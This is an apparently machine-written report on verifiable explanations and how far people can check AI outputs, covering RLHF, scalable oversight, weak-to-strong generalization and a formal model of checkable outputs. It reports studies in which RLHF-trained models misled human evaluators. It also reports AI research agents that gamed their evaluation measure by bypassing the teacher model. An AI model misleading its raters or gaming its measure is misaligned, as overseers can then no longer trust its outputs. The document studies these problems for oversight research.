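# Verifiable explanations and the limits of human checking of AI outputs

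## What it means for a person to check an AI's output

A verifiable explanation of an AI system's output is one that a person can check claim by claim and that lets them confirm something they could not have judged from the output alone. The idea is part of research on overseeing AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. Developers train and supervise such systems largely by having people judge whether their outputs are good. This works only when people can judge the outputs correctly, and explanations are one proposed way to help them do so more often.

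In this report, the *verifier* is whoever decides whether an output is acceptable, and is a human unless stated otherwise. A *feature* is a property of an output on which its acceptability may depend. For a computer program, one feature is that it returns the right result on an empty list, and another is that it does not send the user's passwords to a stranger. The *checking budget* is the time and effort the verifier can spend on one output. A verifier may be unable to judge a feature no matter how long they spend, or may need a week to judge it when they have only ten minutes. A verifier's *capability set* is the set of features they can judge reliably within a given budget. The next section treats it formally.

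### How human judgments train a model

Developers usually use human judgments to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score the model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Training needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would have said. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) found this arrangement attractive because the person only has to recognise a good result, while the algorithm works out which actions lead to one.

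Every step after the first depends on the quality of the ratings. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call the procedure very effective when human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. They give a million lines of extremely complicated code as an example where evaluators could not reliably tell whether the output follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The training algorithm uses the reward model's score, which approximates the raters' verdicts, which in turn approximate correctness. When raters make consistent errors, the model gets better at producing outputs they rate highly, whether or not those outputs are correct.

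*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that raters may reward a wrong answer because it looks convincing, or mark down a correct one because they cannot follow it. The theory of proofs has a term for avoiding each error. A checking procedure is *sound* if it rejects false claims, and *complete* if true claims can be shown to be true. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier who rejects everything is sound and one who approves everything is complete.

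In practice both come in degrees. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested language models as verifiers, measuring the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) and the false negative rate (the share of correct answers rejected). Users care about how many of the accepted answers are correct, which also depends on how often the model being checked is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 90% of the accepted answers are correct. If the problems get harder and the model is right one time in ten, the same verifier accepts as many wrong answers as correct ones. Soundness therefore matters most on hard problems, where people also find it hardest to achieve.

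It is not settled whether RLHF makes people worse at judging AI outputs in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students of computing and engineering ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often, and the rate at which they approved wrong ones rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later examined the study's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. With the full text restored,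 a newer base model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people, so the size of the effect under normal conditions is unknown. They do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In their control run, they withheld the story from the reward model and again shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy barely rose above chance, as expected when neither model had the text that determines the answer.

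### Checking and producing

RLHF depends largely on people being able to judge outputs they could not produce themselves. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Sudoku is the standard example, and *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) uses it. Solving the puzzle may take a long search, but a person with no talent for sudoku can check a solution by confirming that the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes each contain every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Similarly, anyone can check a path through a maze by tracing it with a finger, even if they are bad at solving mazes.

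Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains. When a problem has exactly one correct answer, finding it is computationally harder than verifying it, provided that P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly). When a problem has many correct answers, verifying can be harder, because the producer needs to find only one of them while the verifier must be able to judge any candidate. In the paper's example from graph theory, it is easy to construct two networks with different structures, but it can be hard to establish that two given networks are not the same network drawn in two ways.

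Evidence from actual models modestly supports the idea that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended frontier mathematics, three models wrote solutions and then graded their own steps. Their rate of agreement with human graders was consistently higher than the share of steps they had got right. A model that approved every step would have an agreement rate equal to that share, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This does not show that checking takes less ability or effort than solving.

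A long-range forecast is hard to check when it consists of a single number. Suppose a model says there is a 30% chance that the sea at a certain port will rise by half a metre before 2070. A verifier can wait for decades, which is too late to train the model or plan a sea wall, or make their own forecast, which takes as much work as the original and is probably worse. Leike and colleagues described this difficulty more generally for yes-or-no questions, where there are so few possible outputs that evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it. They held that evaluation becomes the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is only partly true for the forecast. The explanation gives the verifier some claims they can check, for example by comparing the cited tide records with the archive and redoing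 the arithmetic, but they may still miss a factor that it leaves out.

### Scalable oversight and how to test it

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of giving useful human feedback to systems that may be more capable than the people giving it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from a check at the time of use that catches false or harmful outputs. In many proposals, other models help the verifier. One model may criticise another's answer, or two models may argue opposite sides before a judge (debate). In the recursive scheme of Leike and colleagues, people use agents they have already trained to help evaluate the next agent, whose tasks are too complex for people to evaluate alone.

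Such a method is hard to test on outputs that no one can judge, because no one can tell whether it helped. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Samuel Bowman and colleagues took up the following year, avoids this problem by using tasks on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the procedure. Non-experts, who can neither do the task nor oversee the model unaided, supervise it using the technique under test, which is judged by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would have achieved. For example, people without medical training might work with a model on clinical questions, and doctors who took no part would then grade the answers. Relying on experts limits the test, because the technique must eventually work on tasks where no expert can grade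 the answers.

High accuracy among the assisted non-experts can also mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider a judge who believes whatever the model claims. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right over 90% of the time without checking anything. Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Their measure is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that one. If a judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes every claim, the difference is zero because both probabilities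 are 1.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Scalable oversight tries to widen what people can check. *Weak-to-strong generalization* instead leaves poor human judgments unimproved and relies on the model to generalize beyond them. Burns and colleagues hope that a capable model already represents the relevant distinctions from its earlier training. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, in which case the human labels need only point to a distinction the model can already draw.

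Their experiment put a small model in the place of the human. The small model labelled examples, a much larger model trained on those labels, and a copy of the larger model trained on the true labels to provide a ceiling. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A score of zero means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of one means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was a GPT-2-level model, plain training typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and adding a term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Generalization was poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF.

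Later work has qualified these 2023 results more than it has overturned them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's error can fall below the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, so the more closely the student imitates the teacher, the less it can outperform it. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes that the student should learn which weak labels to trust. It reviews evidence of a persistent gap between training on weak labels and training on true ones, and evidence that confidently wrong labels are particularly damaging when the test cases differ from the training cases.

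The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at best 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Both the teacher and student models were small, however. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the same study, reports that the best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the runner-up worsened the coding results. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems brought no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the measure, including one that found the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and bypassed the teacher.

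All these figures depend on a ceiling, which requires true labels. When no one can judge the outputs, no one can compute the ceiling, and a developer who relies on generalization has to infer from easier cases that it worked. The bound of Yao and colleagues also ties the student's result to the teacher's quality, so even this developer has a reason to improve what the human teacher can check.

### Output that outruns its reviewers

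Software developers already face this difficulty daily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who "barely" looks at raw code anymore, and a colleague of his who describes asking one instance of the company's Astra model to read what another has written. Such individual remarks are weak evidence of how a whole company reviews its work. The paper has firmer evidence from leading open-source AI projects, where the volume of code rose while human review comments per line fell. It concludes that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight, exhausting what this report calls the checking budget per output, long before models write code that experts could not understand. Bodkin,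 Sokhansanj and Hadfield also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses the scalable oversight protocols described above in production.

Having another model check the output can introduce errors of its own. Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were also more likely, as verifiers, to accept wrong solutions that they or models of the same family had produced. The researchers tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the newest systems share this weakness.

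Research may pose the harder problem, because even a reviewer with unlimited time could fail to follow the work. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" of ideas and results that people can no longer verify, though its staff could still interpret what the nine agents had done and why. Referees face a similar problem with new mathematical proofs by AI, which a later section discusses. Reviewers may also become less skilled. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

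## How an explanation enlarges what a person can check

The definitions below make it possible to say exactly when explanations widen the range of outputs a person can check. They combine ideas from several related works, because no published paper appears to define the capability set of a human verifier who is given explanations.

### Checkable outputs

Write C for the verifier's capability set and B for the checking budget. For an output y, let R(y) be the set of features that decide whether y is acceptable. The output is *checkable* when the verifier can judge all of these features, and V(C) is the set of all checkable outputs:

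V(C) = {y : R(y) ⊆ C}

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, so a single feature outside C makes an output uncheckable. For example, a reviewer may be able to confirm that a payroll program computes every salary correctly. If they cannot tell whether it also copies the employees' bank details to another computer, they don't know enough to approve it.

R(y) does not depend on which features the verifier thinks of. If the reviewer has never heard of programs that copy data, copying data is still a feature in R(y), and the reviewer may approve a harmful program without noticing that they skipped anything. Strictly, the verifier must also be able to judge whether their list of features is complete.

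The formula also doesn't add up the time needed to judge several features. If B is an hour and each of three features takes 25 minutes to judge, all three are in C, but the verifier doesn't have time to check an output that depends on all of them. A fuller definition would require the total time needed to judge R(y) to be at most B.

The closest precedent is Lang and Forré (2025), *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an AI's behaviour by the strength of each of a finite set of features, and assume that its value to a person is a weighted sum of these strengths. The person rates the behaviour by the strengths they believe it has, and these beliefs may be wrong even if the person has seen everything the AI did. For example, they may lack the competence to tell whether an attempted proof is correct. In these terms, C contains the features that the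 person reliably judges correctly. V(C) is stricter than the weighted sum, in which misjudging a minor feature changes the rating only a little. V(C) therefore suits strict requirements, such as security, better than matters of taste.

Lang and Forré also propose a remedy that leaves the person's abilities as they are and uses a model of the person's beliefs to reinterpret the ratings. In an early experiment they recount, raters watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the rating as approval of grasping, which is what the raters wanted. An explanation would instead correct the raters' belief, for instance by showing the hand from the side.

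Other researchers describe human limits as a quantity instead of a set. Work on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems that surpass human ability, often refers to a capability gap between people and models. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a communication channel in which people first form a judgment and then express it. It derives lower and upper bounds on the trained model's error from the channel's capacity, the amount of information that can pass through it. This helps explain why collecting more labels may not be enough. But capacity alone does not determine which outputs a person can check, since an accountant and a nurse may convey the same amount of information per hour and be able to check different things.

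### What makes an explanation verifiable

Let f be a feature outside C. An explanation of f is *verifiable* if it consists of claims g₁, …, gₖ that all lie in C, if the step from those claims to f also lies in C, and if the whole check stays within the budget:

cost(g₁) + … + cost(gₖ) + cost(step) ≤ B

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a program that repeats a short block of simple instructions will eventually stop. Running the program may not answer this, because a program that is still running after an hour might stop a minute later. An explanation could be that a counter starts at a positive whole number, each repetition lowers it by exactly one, and the program stops when the counter reaches zero. The reviewer can confirm each of these claims by reading the code, and can then conclude that the program stops, because a positive whole number repeatedly lowered by one must reach zero.

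The verifier has to be able to judge this step as well. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) make the same point about explanations of models in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*. Suppose one part of a model computes a patient's risk from their age and another computes it from their blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them or combines them in some other way, so the combination needs its own explanation. Merry and colleagues also define verifiability relative to an audience, which must accept the method of checking as adequate. Whether an explanation of an output is verifiable also depends on the audience. A programmer can verify the explanation of the counter, but someone who finds the counter in the code and does not see what it has to do with stopping cannot.

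A failed explanation of this kind usually doesn't prove its claim false. If the reviewer finds that some repetitions leave the counter unchanged, the explanation has failed, but the program may still stop for another reason. To conclude that it runs forever, the reviewer needs a separate explanation.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare models using explanations of why an answer is wrong, which they call witnesses. A witness might be a counterexample to a lemma or a test case that a program fails. A verifier with a limited budget upholds the witness, rejects it or leaves it unresolved, and must never uphold an invalid one. A person who could not confirm a 50-page proof may well be able to decide whether one disputed step follows from the step before. An upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces a valid witness,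 the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong.

A developer can handle explanations that work in one direction by rejecting every output that lacks one. Similarly, Marro and colleagues let a critic win by showing that an answer leaves out steps the verifier would need to check it within the budget. This puts the burden of explanation on the model that produced the answer. It also makes the check incomplete, because the developer rejects correct outputs that the model cannot explain.

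Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, use "verifiability" for a weaker kind of support. They propose that when an AI makes a prediction no one can yet check, it should also make several that people can check. For example, a model that predicts from a brain scan whether a patient will develop dementia might also predict the patient's age and sex. If it gets these wrong, a doctor has reason to distrust the dementia prediction, but getting them right doesn't show that the dementia prediction is correct. The step from the claims about age and sex to the dementia prediction is outside C, even though the claims themselves are in it.

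### When the set of checkable outputs grows

The extended capability set C⁺ contains everything in C and every feature for which a verifiable explanation is available. Explanations therefore cannot reduce the set of checkable outputs, because if R(y) ⊆ C, then R(y) ⊆ C⁺, and so V(C) ⊆ V(C⁺). The set of checkable outputs grows only if, for at least one output y, R(y) lies inside C⁺ but not inside C.

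This reasoning assumes that the explanations are sound and that the verifier may ignore them. A persuasive but false explanation would add a feature to C⁺ that the verifier cannot actually judge. It could also lead them to abandon a correct judgment they would have made alone, which would shrink C itself. An explanation they must read takes time they need for other features. A later section discusses the complications that arise when verifiers make mistakes.

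Suppose C = {a, b, c} and an AI produces five outputs. The table shows which outputs the verifier can check, depending on which features have explanations.

| Output | R(y) | No explanation | d explained | e explained | d and e explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | {b, c} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | {a, d} | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | {c, d, e} | no | no | no | yes |
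| 5 | {d, e, f} | no | no | no | no |
| Number checkable | | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Explaining e alone makes no additional outputs checkable, however good the explanation, because both outputs that depend on e also depend on d. Once the verifier can judge d, the same explanation makes output 4 checkable. In general, the number of outputs gained by explaining a feature never falls as the verifier becomes able to judge other features, because an output is checkable only when the verifier can judge every feature it depends on. A developer who tests explanations one at a time may therefore discard some that would have been useful in combination. The count also treats all outputs alike, so a score of four checkable outputs out of five is misleading if most of what the AI produces resembles output 5.

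An explanation can help a person check an output even when it contains nothing that was not already there. Everything the reviewer learned about the counter, for instance, was in the code. Such explanations help only because human time and skill are limited. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal decision-maker, who draws every possible inference from the details of a case and the model's prediction, does no better on average when also given an explanation computed from the two. For a verifier with unlimited time and skill, such explanations would therefore leave C⁺ equal to C.

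The ideal decision-maker in this proof also knows in advance how often each combination of details goes with each outcome. Real people do not know this, but a model may have learned some of it from millions of cases. An explanation can pass on some of this knowledge, and a person who remembers it will judge the next case better too.

### Certificates and teaching

An explanation that settles a single case is a *certificate*. The claims about the counter are a certificate that one particular program stops. They don't change C, so the reviewer will need a new certificate for the next program. *Teaching* changes C, so the verifier can later judge a feature without help. Fok and Weld, whose theory of explanations the next part examines, mention in passing that if a model far outperforms people and its explanations convey the patterns it has learned, people may be able to use those patterns in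 future decisions.

Whether it takes less time to check certificates or to teach the reviewer depends on how often the feature comes up. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a certificate, and that after a five-hour course the reviewer can judge the feature unaided in four minutes. The course saves six minutes per output, so it takes 50 outputs to make up the time spent on it. The step is often the most useful thing to teach. A reviewer who understands why a falling counter must reach zero can use every later certificate of this kind. Teaching can therefore enlarge C⁺ as well as C, by enabling the reviewer to verify explanations they could not verify before.

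Teaching is also riskier than giving a certificate, because a false certificate leads to one wrong verdict, while a false rule can distort the reviewer's judgment of every output they apply it to. Before relying on a lesson, a developer would want to test the reviewer on cases that the AI did not choose and whose answers are known.

Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, draws a similar distinction for automated checkers. A checker's *native reach* is the set of tasks for which it can accept some solution using its default support. Its *closure frontier* is the set of tasks for which it can do so using any support the rules permit. These correspond roughly to V(C) and V(C⁺), except that Lu's sets contain tasks, whereas V contains individual outputs. Making optional support part of the default enlarges the native reach without changing the closure frontier,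 much as people might learn to judge for themselves what they could previously judge only with explanations.

Lu also shows how easily an observer could mistake better search for an ability to solve more problems. In his experiment, an agent repairs small logic programs with eight yes-or-no inputs and seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. The agent changes gates until the program's behaviour matches a hidden target. If it may change all seven, it can match 2,187 targets. Trying candidates blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. When the agent used the counterexample that the checker returned after each failure, it needed about ten. Both methods reached the same 2,187 targets if allowed to finish.

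When the agent may change only the four gates nearest the inputs, it can match 81 targets, and a better search cannot add more. One target it cannot match is a program that returns one when the first four inputs are all on or the last four are all on. When the first four are on and the last four are off, this target requires a one. But the gates that receive only zeros return zero, whether they are AND, OR or XOR, and the last gate is fixed as AND, so it returns zero as well.

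The same confusion can arise when people do the checking. If reviewers approve more outputs after a model update, the model may have become better at producing the kinds of output they could already judge. To show that V has grown, a developer needs an output that the reviewers can check now but could not before.

### Do explanations help only when they allow verification?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies a similar idea to people who make decisions after an AI recommends an answer and, in some cases, explains it. The person and the AI achieve *complementary performance* when they do better together than either would alone. The paper argues that an explanation leads to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Merely deferring to a good AI isn't enough, because the person can then match its accuracy but never exceed it.

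Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the AI says whether there is a way from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person can believe the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, the person can trace it and accept the answer if the path crosses no wall. They need to solve the maze themselves only if the path does cross one. Fok and Weld compare this with a classic problem in computer science, which is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. As with sudoku, checking a proposed colouring is much quicker than finding one.

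Simple arithmetic shows how much verification can contribute. If the AI is right with probability q and the person with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, the team succeeds with probability

q + (1 − q)h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. These figures hold only if each person is as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest. If the person and the AI tend to get the same images wrong, the team gains less. The figures also leave out the effort of checking.

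Most explanations that researchers had tested by then were unlike the path through the maze. They typically showed which parts of the input had most influenced the AI. Fok and Weld illustrate the difference with two explanations that both highlight text. In the first, an AI is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, which settles the question. In the second, an AI is asked whether a film review is favourable and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words do express praise and may have driven the AI's answer, but they don't show that the review as a whole is favourable.

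Explanations of this second kind can still expose a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often enough to matter, because an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis. If it gives a bad reason for a correct diagnosis, the doctor may reject the diagnosis. Even a doctor who avoids that error has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

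They also conclude that *faithfulness*, whether an explanation describes what the model actually computed, matters little for a single decision. If an AI guesses the way through a maze and constructs the path afterwards, the path is as easy to check as one found by search. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to debug the AI or predict how it will behave on other mazes.

The theory draws on older research into how groups solve problems. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos held that a group member can demonstrate a solution to the others under four conditions. The group must share a language or a mathematical system. It must have enough information to solve the problem. Members who could not find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. The definition of a verifiable explanation covers most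 of this but omits motivation, which an AI trained to win approval may lack.

In Fok and Weld's second maze example, the AI must say which of three exits is closest to the start. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the route to the recommended exit would not help a person check the answer, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. The person could compare the lengths of the three routes, but would still have to trust that each is the shortest to its exit, since there might be a shorter one that the AI has not drawn. The comparison is conclusive only if the person knows that the maze has no loops, and hence only one route to each exit.

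A different explanation would close this gap, in which the AI numbers every square, with 0 at the start, so that adjoining squares with no wall between them differ by at most one. Any route to an exit marked 25 must then take at least 25 steps, because the number can rise by at most one per step. If the recommended exit has a route of 20 steps and the other exits are marked 20 or more, no exit is closer. In a 30-by-30 maze, however, the person has to inspect 900 numbers, which may take longer than solving the maze. The claims and the step would be in C, but the explanation could exceed B.

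Fok and Weld observe that even in the simple maze, a path that runs through a wall does not show that there is no way out. The AI could show this with a different drawing, by shading a region that contains the start but not the exit. The person could then follow the region's border to check that no gap leads to the rest of the maze. For the three-colour problem, nobody knows an equally short way to explain every "no" answer.

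The evidence for the theory is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation neither allowed verification nor led to complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. In five it did both. In the remaining three, the team achieved complementary performance although the explanation did not allow verification, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

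The classification fits the results perfectly, but Fok and Weld chose which explanations counted as allowing verification, and they already knew the results of the published studies they were classifying. Some explanations could have been classified differently. They count written rationales as allowing verification for trivia questions but not for logical reasoning, where one might expect people to be able to follow an argument. The experiments also differed in their tasks and in whether people could question the AI, so something other than verifiability may explain the results.

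Later evidence mostly supports this. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. It found no significant improvement from the explanations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking facts in AI outputs. They relied too much on the AI when shown its explanation, verdict and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when shown only search results and evidence. This comparison is stronger evidence than the table because the task stayed the same. Seeing the evidence lets people check the fact themselves instead of mainly agreeing with a verdict.

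Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only insofar as they help a person verify an AI's answer is harder to defend when outcomes are uncertain. Guo and colleagues examined a biopsy decision using hospital data that included chest X-rays. They estimated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from each of four kinds of explanation alone. Similar past cases were more informative than scores for the influence of each part of the input, though every kind was much less informative than the full details. A similar case can improve the odds of a good decision by a doctor who would have missed something in the X-ray, even though it cannot verify that the patient has the disease.

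Fok and Weld partly allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree. An explanation that highlights 90% of the path through a maze may save enough effort to be useful. But if any explanation that helps people separate good advice from bad counts as partial verification, the theory becomes true by definition. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure verifiability before they know whether the explanation helped. One group could judge the claims and the step separately, within a fixed time, while a second group used the whole explanation to make decisions. If the theory is right, the second group will outperform both the AI and unaided people only on tasks where the first group judged reliably.

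## When people and AI share too little for explanation to help

An explanation has to end in claims that the person can judge. The AI must be able to judge them too, or it cannot tell which are true and worth offering. The features that both can judge are their *overlap*. If the overlap is small, as it may be for predicted protein structures, C⁺ may be no more useful than C, the set of features that the person can judge unaided.

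An explanation can fail to help in four ways. It may ultimately rely on concepts the person lacks, or the features it explains may not be enough to make up a complete output. Checking it may take more time than is available. Or the first round of explanations may add nothing for later rounds to build on.

### Concepts the person lacks

Suppose a chess program advises a beginner to give up a pawn to gain space. The beginner doesn't know what space means in chess, but if the program defines it as the number of squares a side's pawns control, the beginner can count them for each side. If the program then claims that the extra space is worth more than the lost pawn, the beginner can't check this by counting. The program could support the claim with others about weak squares and active pieces, but these would be just as unfamiliar. More explanation helps only if it eventually reaches claims the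 beginner can judge.

People can sometimes learn the concepts they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach strong chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They represented each idea as a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes from a position. To find a direction, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search, then computed the simplest direction along which positions in the chosen line scored at least as high as those in the worse lines.

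The researchers applied two filters to the candidates. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, and removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both.

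The researchers say that some or many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. A network may also find different things easy to learn than a person does. For these reasons, the result doesn't show that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is beyond people.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally they attempted new ones. The share of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42% for one player, and from 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% for the others. With only 12 or 16 puzzles per player in each phase, the gains were five, three, two and one more puzzles solved.

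The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis, and the final puzzles may have been easier, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teaching. Results varied between concepts. One player found AlphaZero's move in none of four puzzles about restricting the opponent's pieces before the lesson, and in two of four afterwards. On a concept that favours space over material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a different puzzle afterwards.

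Even if the teaching worked, the pupils were among the best players in the world and probably had about as much in common with AlphaZero as any person does. A player can also choose the same move as AlphaZero without being able to confirm that it is the best one.

### Verifiers outside their field

A verifier who lacks the relevant concepts may still accept an explanation that sounds right. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) studied this in *Trust but Verify*, using one language model as a prover and a second as a verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five small claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it selects as most suspicious. The prover may then defend the claim or change its answer. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

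The method worked well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. It marked 77% of the answers as reliable, and 84% of these were correct, compared with 52% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions, the same pair did worse than marking answers at random. Only 15% of the answers marked as reliable were correct, compared with about 22% of the rest.

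Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. When they used GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier on the same exam, 59% of the answers marked as reliable were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they had changed both models.

They also compared two verifiers on GPQA Diamond, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover both times. The accuracy gap between the reliable answers and the rest was 7 percentage points with the small model Flash-Lite and 17 with GPT-5.5-pro. But the GPT-5.5-pro runs allowed up to six attempts per question, which may explain some of the difference.

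The gap also varied by field. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, it was 49 points in mathematics. In engineering, which had only 25 questions, the gap was reversed, with 31% of the reliable answers correct and 56% of the rest.

A verifier does not always need to know the field. When GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4 on chemistry, it accepted only 16% of the answers, but all of these were correct. Sedoc and colleagues point out that a wrong sign or ratio can break a derivation, and that a verifier can notice this by asking how one step follows from another. The knowledge that the prover and verifier share may then consist of logic and arithmetic. Asking about the steps doesn't help when the prover confidently states a false fact. The verifier also missed many correct answers, since just over half of the chemistry answers it did not mark as reliable were correct.

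It is unclear how far these results apply to people, who may be better at recognising that a question is beyond them. A person who recognises this can decline to judge, which leaves the output unchecked but avoids a false approval.

### Explained features that complete no output

Even a clear explanation completes no output if other features are still missing, as with feature e in the earlier table. A simple calculation shows how common this may be. Suppose each output depends on m features and the person can judge a share p of all features. If the features are independent, so that being able to judge one feature of an output says nothing about the others, the share of outputs that the person can check is

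p^m

With m = 10, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies this share by 1,024, but only from about one in ten billion to one in ten million. The person would probably still be unable to check any of a million outputs. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the share from 35% to 60%, so the person could check 250,000 more outputs in every million.

The difference arises because a typical output is missing nine features when p = 0.1, and explaining one or two of them is not enough. When p = 0.9, about 39% of outputs are missing exactly one feature, so one explanation is enough for each of those. Under these assumptions, a person must be able to judge about 93% of all features to check half of the outputs.

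Features are rarely independent in practice. A programmer who can judge one property of a database query can probably judge others, but may be unable to judge anything about encryption. The table shows what happens if the ten features belong to two fields of five, and the person can judge either all or none of the features in each field. The last column covers the extreme case where all ten belong to one field.

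| p | Independent features | Two fields of five | One field of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4% | 20% |
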